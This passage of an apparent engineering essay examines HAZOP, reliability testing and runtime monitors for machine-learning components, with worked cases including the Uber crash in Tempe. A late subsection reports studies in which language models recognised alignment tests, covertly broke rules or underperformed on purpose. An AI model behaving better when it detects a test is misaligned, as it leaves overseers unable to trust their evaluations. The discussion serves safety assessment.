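An older study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration uses HAZOP in a smaller role. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) drew a block diagram of a generic design, listed the functions of its components, and applied seven guidewords to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked function. They then asked how each malfunction would affect the vehicle.

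Hawkins reports 24 functions and 113 hazardous malfunctions in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York's programme on autonomous systems. The seven guidewords and 24 functions make 168 pairs, though a pair could yield more than one malfunction. Becker and colleagues reduced the results to five hazards for the whole vehicle by combining the HAZOP with an STPA. One was too little sideways adjustment, which would let the car leave its lane. This supports the defence's claim that many different faults can lead to the same few harms. A car that steers too little will leave its lane whether a circuit has failed or the camera software has misread the road.

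But Becker and colleagues excluded failures of sensors or their software that did not come from faulty electronics, and they name perception failures and poor lighting as examples. Their study therefore does not cover a camera system that misreads a worn lane marking while all its circuits work, although a black-box HAZOP has to deal with this kind of error. They used the HAZOP to find hazards but did not derive their safety requirements directly from it. They obtained 47 functional and 26 additional requirements from STPA and an analysis of failure modes.

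Hawkins criticises this application of HAZOP for concentrating more on malfunctioning components than on the vehicle's behaviour. Deviations in automated driving can also come from mistakes in the specification, from interactions with the driver or surroundings, and from use outside the intended conditions. He gives alternative guidewords, with separate sets for perception, planning and action. The planning set includes "conflicting" and "physically not possible". But he offers these only as guidance, and says there is little advice on how to adapt guidewords to automated driving or how detailed the scenarios should be.

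A more recent worksheet, in the conference slides *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), uses words specific to AI. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded the work, but the slides carry a disclaimer that their contents do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. They apply several adapted methods to a small driverless flatbed that carries materials and finished parts between machines in a factory. The vehicle has cameras and lidar, and an AI "black-box" makes all its steering and speed decisions.

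The excerpt from the HAZOP has five rows:

- With "misinterpretation", the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space and may hit a structure or a person.
- With "bias amplification", it detects some kinds of object poorly, such as dark ones, because the training data had too few of them.
- With "overconfidence", it attempts risky manoeuvres because its confidence in having a clear path is too high.
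- With "drift", its performance gets worse over time as the factory or the equipment changes.
- With "generalisation failure", it does not respond properly to an arrangement of obstacles that it has not met before.

Most of these words describe why the AI made an error, while Molloy and McDermid's describe how its output is wrong. An overlooked dark object and a reflective floor mistaken for open space could both reach the steering software as the same deviation, "no obstacle reported". Chambers's wording makes it easier to see from a row how to improve the model. For dark objects, he recommends more varied training data, including cases at the limits of normal use. But two rows may describe one hazard and depend on the same safeguard, and a team that sorts its discussion by cause could miss this.

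"Drift" is also useful because the ten perception guidewords suit a single event, such as one closing of a train door, and none of them covers a model that gets worse from month to month. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests asking whether this is happening to the train's obstacle detector, as part of a standard HAZOP. A team could do so by treating performance over time as another property of the output, while keeping the ordinary guidewords.

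Chambers presents his worksheet as conceptual, and his case study covers AI-related hazards but not hardware faults. He says the case study provides practical evidence for the adapted approach. The slides show that an engineer can fill in the worksheet, but they do not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP or with real vehicle accidents, so they provide little evidence on whether teams need the new guide words.

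### What the perception tables leave out

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that their method is limited because its tables examine a camera or a radar by itself, while cars generally combine several sensors. They think each sensor must be studied separately because sensors fail in different ways, and they argue that a weakness in one can lead to a requirement that another meets.

The tables also have no column for the car's operating mode, although underestimating the speed of the vehicle ahead has different effects when the car is moving off from a standstill than when it is holding a steady speed. Molloy and McDermid do not study complete industrial systems, which would show how the work grows. They think the burden will be manageable because engineers can reuse the analysis of standard features. Aircraft makers already do this with lists of known hazards, which they extend for unusual designs.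 For example, the Airbus A380 has landing-gear wheels that can be steered, so its list must include the hazard of landing with the wheels at an angle.

Common-cause failures are a more serious omission for the defence. Molloy and McDermid say that perception systems may be prone to many of them, because the sensors and the tasks that use their data are closely connected, but they treat analysing them as outside the paper's scope.

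A HAZOP worksheet is poorly suited to finding these failures, since each row normally covers one deviation, with the rest of the system assumed to be working. Low sun, for example, might hide both the lane markings and the vehicle ahead from the same camera. The two errors would appear in separate rows, with no indication that they are likely to happen together. Checking every pair among the 46 deviations would take 1,035 further discussions. A more practical approach is to ask whether the cause of each deviation could also disable the safeguards listed against it.

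### The Uber crash in Tempe

The method can be tried on a real system that was involved in a fatal crash in 2018. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It initially classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never correctly predicted her path.

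The guideword "intermittent" fits the changing classification, but the team can see the danger only by asking how the changes affected the path-prediction software. That software predicted an object's path from its class and refined the prediction using its previous positions. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which were the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It might then predict that a newly classified bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

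A HAZOP team that found this problem could write a simple requirement that the tracking software keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber made that change after the crash. The black-box approach needs requirements like this one, which would have helped even if the classifier had kept making the same errors.

The guide word "late" identifies a second set of design problems. The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the system was designed to hold back braking for the first second of an emergency, and it gave the operator no alert at that point. It would then brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, relying on the operator to intervene.

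Those limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching full braking takes 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the time that remained. At its approach speed of 45 miles per hour, the Volvo could have stopped within the same limits in about 3.6 seconds. The 5.6 seconds after the first detection would therefore have been enough, even with the one-second delay, if the system had predicted early on that Herzberg would cross. A team tracing the effects of "late" downstream could have asked for an immediate alert and for hard braking to reduce the harm of an unavoidable crash.

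The result also depends on where the team draws the boundary. Molloy and McDermid combine sensing and understanding in one block. If that block also includes the tracker, the team can see that the predicted path is wrong but may have no reason to ask how the tracker handles a change of class. If the boundary is at the classifier's output, the tracker receives that output, and the question arises directly. Treating the learned model as a black box works better here than treating the whole perception system that way.

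The stated intent matters just as much. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their speed and direction to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. A HAZOP team that copied its intent from this design might have accepted the missing goal as normal. To catch the omission, the team would have had to start from what safe driving requires, which is to predict the path of anyone who may enter the road.

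The case also shows that the deviation must be described carefully. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate "late", saying that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. But according to the NTSB, that was when the system determined that a collision was imminent, and the classifications listed in the NTSB's account of the crash do not include "pedestrian". WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified her at that moment as a bicycle moving into the car's path. "Late" still applies, but to the recognition of a collision course, and a requirement to recognize pedestrians faster would not have dealt with that delay.

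The method therefore gives a plausible account of what went wrong in the software, but this is weak evidence that it would have prevented the crash. Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords partly by studying reported failures of perception systems, and Tempe is their own example of both "late" and "intermittent", so the guidewords would be expected to fit it. The right row is also easy to pick out in hindsight, but a team working before the crash would have had to notice it among many others and persuade Uber to act on it. The NTSB also found causes outside the software. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and named Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

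The work by Becker and colleagues ran from July 2015 to October 2016, before the Uber crash, and their seven guidewords already included "intermittent". The word is therefore not just a product of hindsight, which counts slightly in the method's favour. However, their study would not have covered Uber's classification errors because it excluded perception failures.

A fairer test would have a team study the design of a system without knowing how it later failed, then compare the team's worksheet with the actual failures. Molloy and McDermid do not report such a test. They had begun applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback. That could show whether a team can carry out the study in reasonable time, but a small indoor robot is unlikely to have enough serious failures to show how many the study missed.

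## Can testing measure the risk that the HAZOP leaves open?

The train-door worksheet doesn't show whether the model will miss a passenger once a month or once a century, and the defence of HAZOP relies on testing to measure that rate. How much testing can establish by counting misses depends mainly on how low the rate has to be.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let *p* be the probability that the model misses a person in a closing door. If the trials are independent of each other, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers want to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run very unlikely, and by convention "very unlikely" usually means 5 per cent. The borderline value of *p* therefore satisfies

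(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Therefore *n* independent trials without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test procedure is, not how reliable the model is. If the true failure rate were 3/*n* or worse, *n* trials without a failure would occur no more than one time in 20.

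The engineers need about 30,000 trials without a miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. On the train, a trial is one person standing in a doorway when the door is due to close. If 2,000 people a year do this, 30,000 trials will take 15 years of service.

If the model misses one person during the test, the engineers need about 47,000 trials, or nearly 24 years of testing, to support the same claim. Even a model that misses 1 person in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a miss.

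All the camera frames of one passenger count as one trial, even though the model in the worked example sends ten messages a second. Thirty frames of the same passenger are nearly the same picture, so a model that misses the passenger in the first frame will probably miss them in the rest.

### Very low rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. For civil airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and the system is only one of many on board. By the 3/*n* rule, with *n* counted in hours instead of trials, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion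 hours of failure-free operation. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued against such testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system whose probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

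Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by repairing the software after each failure and predicting its reliability from the trend. In an earlier experiment on six programs, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to under 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. They extended that trend to the reliability a flight system would need, and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, their estimates for finding the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

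Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

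*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they match this rate, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

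That is the easier case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, and that the task gets harder as the cars get better, because there are fewer failures to count. Injuries require far less driving: at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a few million miles without one would be enough.

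Larger fleets would shorten the testing without making it possible to finish before release. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months, but a company running that many driverless cars on the road day and night has, for most purposes, already released them.

### What the engineers knew beforehand

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which uses the results to update what an observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system will run for another *s* hours after *t* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9 per cent.

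An observer who has good reasons for confidence before testing can claim more, but mostly because of those reasons. In one of their examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the testers will run the system for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the target, the observer must almost believe that it does before the test begins.

A contributor to an engineers' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), objects that Kalra and Paddock calculate their figures for driving as if nobody knew anything about a car except its mileage. No company would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The contributor and colleagues redid the calculation with that prior confidence included and still found strong claims hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

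It is not obvious where strong prior confidence in a learned component would come from. Littlewood and Strigini list the usual sources in engineering, which include simple designs, small changes to a trusted product, and a method that has worked before. Even a method's past success is weak evidence by itself. If a method has succeeded on ten projects in a row, an observer with no earlier opinion of it would put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11 in 12. Image models are not simple designs, and nobody can inspect one to confirm that it differs from its predecessor only in small ways.

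### What remains feasible

These arguments rule out only some claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that standards will leave such figures out because they may not be possible in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

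The train door is one of the more promising cases. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a first failure in a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 months in a system with one input a day. A door model receives only a few demands a day, and engineers can test it by replaying recordings. At five seconds each, 30,000 recorded door closings would take about 42 hours to replay.

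Someone then has to collect 30,000 different recordings that resemble real service and decide the right answer for each. If people label one recording in 1,000 wrongly, the set contains about 30 wrong labels, each of which may make a correct answer look like a miss or hide a real one, and the engineers are trying to show that there are no more than three misses. Littlewood and Strigini write more generally in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt now centres on whether the test equipment and the source of the "right" answers can be trusted.

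Joining a HAZOP to a fault tree also reduces the testing needed. If the door must trap no more than one person in 10 million, a direct test would take 30 million trials, or 15,000 years of service. With the earlier figure of one strip failure in 1,000 closings, the model only needs a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and engineers can test the two parts separately. This advantage holds only if the model and the strip do not tend to fail together.

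### From a HAZOP to a tested rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work through the whole assurance process for learned classifiers. They begin with the properties that a system must keep, such as a safe distance from obstacles, and run a HAZOP on deviations from them. A remedy found in the HAZOP may add a new property, so they repeat the study until no new properties appear.

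One deviation in a HAZOP can have several causes and several consequences, so a HAZOP row does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore write out each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence. The causes become the basic events of the tree, the consequences become its top events, and the analysts add "and" and "or" gates between the events in the chain. They then set a tolerable probability for the top event and work down the tree, trying different values until they find a practical share for each basic event. The share assigned to "misclassification" is the target for the model. If the model misses its target, the developers retrain it or change something else in the design.

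To check a model against its target, Dong and colleagues estimate the *probability of misclassification per random input*. The word "random" refers to the operational profile, so an input counts in proportion to how often it turns up in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up the products:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the model's error rate inside that cell.

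Suppose a door camera's use is divided into three very large cells, with 90 per cent in daylight, 9 per cent at dusk and 1 per cent in low sun. In this invented example, the camera misses 1 person in 10,000 in daylight, 1 in 1,000 at dusk and 1 in 100 in low sun. The total miss rate, weighted by use, is 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.0001, or 2.8 misses per 10,000 people. Low sun accounts for more than a third of the misses but only 1 per cent of the use.

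Dong and colleagues make their cells far smaller than this, and proceed in four steps:

1. They measure the shortest distance between any two examples with different labels, and make each cell smaller than that, so that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell by fitting a smooth probability curve to the collected data.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
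4. They add up the weighted cells, carry the uncertainty through the sum, and report an upper limit as well as a best estimate.

They first tried this on artificial data, in which each input is a point on a square and the model must assign it to one of two classes. One dataset comes from a challenge by the railway company Siemens Mobility, where the points could stand for red and green signals.

| Data set | Error on the test set | Average over all cells | Estimate weighted by use | Upper limit (97.5% confidence) |
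|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data, 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens example, the weighted estimate is worse than the plain average because the model's errors lie near the boundary between the classes, where most of the inputs also fall. The method is meant to reveal this kind of difference.

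The gap between the first column of figures and the last is more troubling. If the data represent real use, as the method assumes, then the error on the test set is an estimate of the same rate. Yet the test error is nearly four times the upper limit in the Siemens example and almost ten times the limit for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model is robust. A small test set may explain part of it, and the third step may also contribute. Counting errors in a cell requires its correct label, but many cells contain no labelled data, so for those cells they take a majority vote of the model's own answers. A cell that the model consistently gets wrong therefore counts as right. They accept that this is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it does worse than guessing, and suggest paying people to label more cells. The narrow limits in the table do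 not allow for this kind of error.

Photographs have too many possible cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a handful of numbers, estimate the operational profile in terms of those numbers, and test a sample of small regions around the images they have. Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and then docks. It must recognise six kinds of object, including a gas tank and its own docking cage. One row of the HAZOP applies the guideword "wrong value" to the flow from object detection to path planning. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation and a collision. The remedies include acoustic guidance, keeping the greatest safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

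The chain still lacks a figure for tolerable risk. Dong and colleagues propose basing it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they warn that such records may not exist and urge the industry to start collecting them. The study therefore shows how a HAZOP row leads to a requirement for a tested rate, and how to estimate that rate, but not whether any particular vehicle was safe enough.

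They did find that the estimates stabilized as they sampled more regions. They also found that *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs, lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle. But for a real ground robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, the same training cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that it could make the robot less reliable.

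The method rests on seven assumptions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge problems with several of them. Developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of example, so the data may not match real use. It is also hard in practice to justify assuming that the cell estimates are independent. The method covers only classification, and Dong and colleagues leave location, timing and tracking to future work. A HAZOP team could therefore get a rate for "no" or "other than" but not for "late" or "intermittent".

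### Use that differs from the test

As with the train that runs to a hospital, the error rate depends on the situations in which the model is used. In the invented lighting example, moving the camera to a platform that faces west might raise the share of low sun from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, mostly in place of daylight. The miss rate would then rise from 2.8 to 11.7 per 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini warned about this for ordinary software in 1993. A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and not at another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

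Engineers can still set a limit if they know how much the two mixtures differ. If no situation is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use cannot exceed *k* times the rate in the test, and the limit after *n* clean trials becomes 3*k*/*n*. For the west-facing platform, *k* is 10, so 30,000 clean trials support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. This method gives no limit if a situation that occurs in use never arose in the test.

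Test designers often create a mismatch on purpose. Adelard notes that test data should represent the items of concern and may contain them in different proportions from the training data. This helps to find weaknesses, because a test with many wheelchair users will show sooner whether the model misses them. But engineers cannot then take the failure rate in service directly from the results. They have to weight each group by how common it is in service, which requires the operational profile.

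### Errors concentrated on one group

A good average can hide a group that the model always misses, as with the wheelchair users. Even a test with the right mixture may not include anyone from that group. Suppose the door model misses every passenger who has collapsed across the threshold, because everyone in its training images was upright, and that such people make up 1 in 100,000 trials. The chance that none of them appears in 30,000 trials is (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, and in that case the test would not reveal the failure.

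Their claim would be true, because 1 miss in 100,000 is well below the target of 1 in 10,000. On one line with 2,000 trials a year, the model would miss a collapsed passenger about once in 50 years. If a hundred similar lines used the model, together they would miss about two collapsed passengers a year.

Testing for longer is a poor remedy, because it would take 300,000 trials, or 150 years on one line, to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one such passenger. The method of Dong and colleagues does not solve the problem either. It samples around images already collected, so people missing from the collection are not counted in the estimate.

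A better way is to stage the case. To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for collapsed passengers, engineers need 3,000 suitably varied trials with people lying in doorways, all without a miss. That is laborious but possible, though testing 20 groups to 1 in 10,000 each would take 600,000 trials. More importantly, engineers can test only the groups that somebody has thought of. A HAZOP can help testers identify these groups when the team discusses who might be in the doorway.

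### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a model responds to a test case as it would to the same case in service. That assumption is safe for the door model, which gives the same answer to the same image wherever the image comes from. A language model, however, may detect from the wording or setting of a task that it is being tested, and so respond differently.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself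 reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

Later that month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had recognised many of its alignment tests as tests, and had generally behaved unusually well after doing so. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

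This makes the 3/*n* rule unreliable, and running more trials does not fix it. Suppose a language model recognises 99 per cent of the test cases and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 300 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence about real use, and they support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. The engineers would also not know the 99 per cent figure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Records of real service avoid this problem, but any failure they include has already reached the people the test was meant to protect.

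## Can monitors and independent safeguards contain the model's errors?

Even after testing, the model will sooner or later miss somebody, at a rate engineers know only roughly. The case for keeping HAZOP then depends on the rest of the system noticing the error or limiting the harm. This is difficult partly because a model's wrong answer looks like any other answer. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 practitioners, and 19 of them listed such "silent failures" among their five main problems with models in use. Nineteen also said they found out about bad outputs from users, while 16 used monitoring tools. The sample is small, but the answers are worrying for safety work, because on a train the user reporting the error would be a passenger whom the door had already hit.

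### What each mechanism has to detect

Designers can put several kinds of mechanism around a model. Nearly all of them have to detect something before they can help.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Check for unfamiliar inputs | Rejects inputs unlike the training data | That an input is unusual |
| Confidence threshold | Rejects answers the model reports as uncertain | Nothing beyond the model's own score, so it catches only errors with low scores |
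| Drift alarm | Warns that conditions or error rates have changed | A change across many inputs |
| Human supervisor | Overrides the system | A wrong action, in time to stop it |
| Doer and checker | Lets a second component overrule the first | A wrong output or its physical effects |
| Fallback controller | Takes over with simpler, more cautious behaviour | The moment to switch |
| Redundancy | Compares or combines several components | A disagreement between them |
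| Physical limit | Caps speed or force, or keeps people away | Nothing, or something simple such as speed |

Runtime monitors such as input checks, confidence thresholds and drift alarms only raise a signal, so the system also needs a safe response. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train that loses its lidar and continues on cameras alone, but drives more slowly and keeps farther from obstacles. A fallback like this can fail because nothing triggers it, or because the simpler controller cannot handle the situation when it takes over.

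A model's confidence scores can match its accuracy on average even when it is confidently wrong about every wheelchair user, and a confidence threshold would let all of those errors through.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, spotting inputs that differ from the training data. The assumption is that a model does well on familiar inputs and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors instead, because a model can be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones.

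A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs can also reject inputs the model gets right. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a network that had classified 94 per cent of the originals correctly still classified 80 per cent correctly after moderate brightening. Rejecting all of those moderately brightened pictures would discard four correct answers for every error stopped. Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous, because the monitor lets them pass.

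To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, and counted how many of the model's errors it would have stopped. They repeated this for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed things outside the model's categories, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and the rest contained pictures altered by an attack method to fool the model.

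The detector did best on things outside the model's categories, because the model cannot be right about those. Even there, it missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse on altered pictures and attacks. This detector already identified unfamiliar inputs perfectly, so better detection of them could not have caught the errors it missed.

Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unfamiliar images or on finding the model's errors. A supplier's good score on unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will make a train door safer.

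### How many errors real monitors catch

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained a small detector on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, showing 79 runways that it had not seen. It made an error on about 20 per cent of them. They then put three monitors around it:

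- A position check compares the aircraft's position and angle with the approach for which the designers built the system. It uses other sensors and does not look at the picture.
- An image check measures brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and the amount of edges, and rejects pictures outside the usual range of the training images.
- An internal check compares values from the network's last layer before the output with the values it produced for correct detections in training.

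The table restates their results as shares, so that the errors caught can be compared with the number of images rejected.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's errors caught | Right answers rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| Image check | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Internal check | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

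Together, the three monitors reject 41 per cent of the images and catch 48 per cent of the errors, which is only slightly better than chance, and three out of four rejections are false alarms. A monitor that rejected 20 per cent of images at random would catch about 20 per cent of the errors, and the position check and the image check hardly improve on that. The internal check catches about twice as many errors as random rejection would.

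Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, because their separate gains nearly add up when combined. But the gains of three random monitors would also nearly add up, so this is not good evidence that each of their monitors finds a different kind of error.

The experiment's design put the monitors at a disadvantage. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they counted even a slightly misplaced box as an error. The position check is meant to keep the system within its intended conditions, whether or not the model would have erred. Still, they conclude that the false alarms make these monitors unfit for safety-critical use at present.

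They also damaged the test images with noise, blur, fog and extra brightness. The image check was much more useful on these images. With strong blur or noise, it rejected every image, including all those the model got wrong. But the result depended on the type of damage. Under a medium level of "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the image check caught only 16 per cent of those errors, fewer than random rejection would have caught.

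At the heaviest noise level, the model was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the internal check caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model it supervises, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. This is a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly separate parts fail at the same time for the same reason.

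The experiment also raises a difficulty for the black-box approach, because the monitor that did best on ordinary images read the network's internal values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, lists three things to monitor: the input, the output, and the model's internal representation of the situation. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when the model has not picked up the runway features that the answer should depend on. So the engineers who build the monitor may need to look inside the model even if the HAZOP team does not.

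Monitors for software agents face a similar trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a simple monitor that intervenes when an agent gets stuck in a loop. At a setting that produced no false alarms, the monitor caught 11.3 per cent of the failures.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm does no good if it comes too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the state of the simulation at regular points in each run so that they could return to any of them and try different responses, such as carrying on or making a scripted recovery move. They ran 128,340 of these alternative endings.

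In one setting, the robot failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs included a point where continuing had at least a 50% chance of success. Adding the recovery move as an option raised that number to 34, so in nearly half of the failures neither option had a 50% chance at any point. In other settings, the recovery move made things worse. A fallback therefore needs its own hazard study, with its own guidewords.

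Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out how many false alarms a system can afford if it responds to each alarm by stopping and starting again. For a detector that catches every failure, the calculation comes to

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (saving per failure caught ÷ cost per false alarm).

Suppose that one run in ten fails, that a detector catches every failure, and that stopping a failing run early saves a fifth of the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the alarms then breaks even if about 2.2 per cent of successful runs trigger a false alarm (1/9 × 1/5). At the measured costs, an ideal detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The real monitors had favourable scores on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 assessments, but in all 15 cost comparisons, acting on a monitor's alarms cost at least as much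 as never intervening.

A failed run in the simulation mostly loses time and hurts nobody, but a train door can close on a person. Suppose that the door closes 200,000 times a year, that 10 of those closings are on somebody the model missed, and that the operator considers each of those 10 as bad as 1,000 needless delays. A monitor that caught all 10 would break even at 10,000 needless delays a year, or 5 per cent of closings. The runway monitors rejected right answers on 31 per cent of images, and at that rate they would delay the door about 62,000 times a year.

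### Alarms for gradual change

A drift alarm is meant to detect changes over weeks or months, such as a new lighting system or a shift in the kinds of passengers. Monitoring the inputs is easy, but Guérin and colleagues showed that a change in the inputs need not mean more errors. Monitoring the error rate directly requires knowing the right answers.

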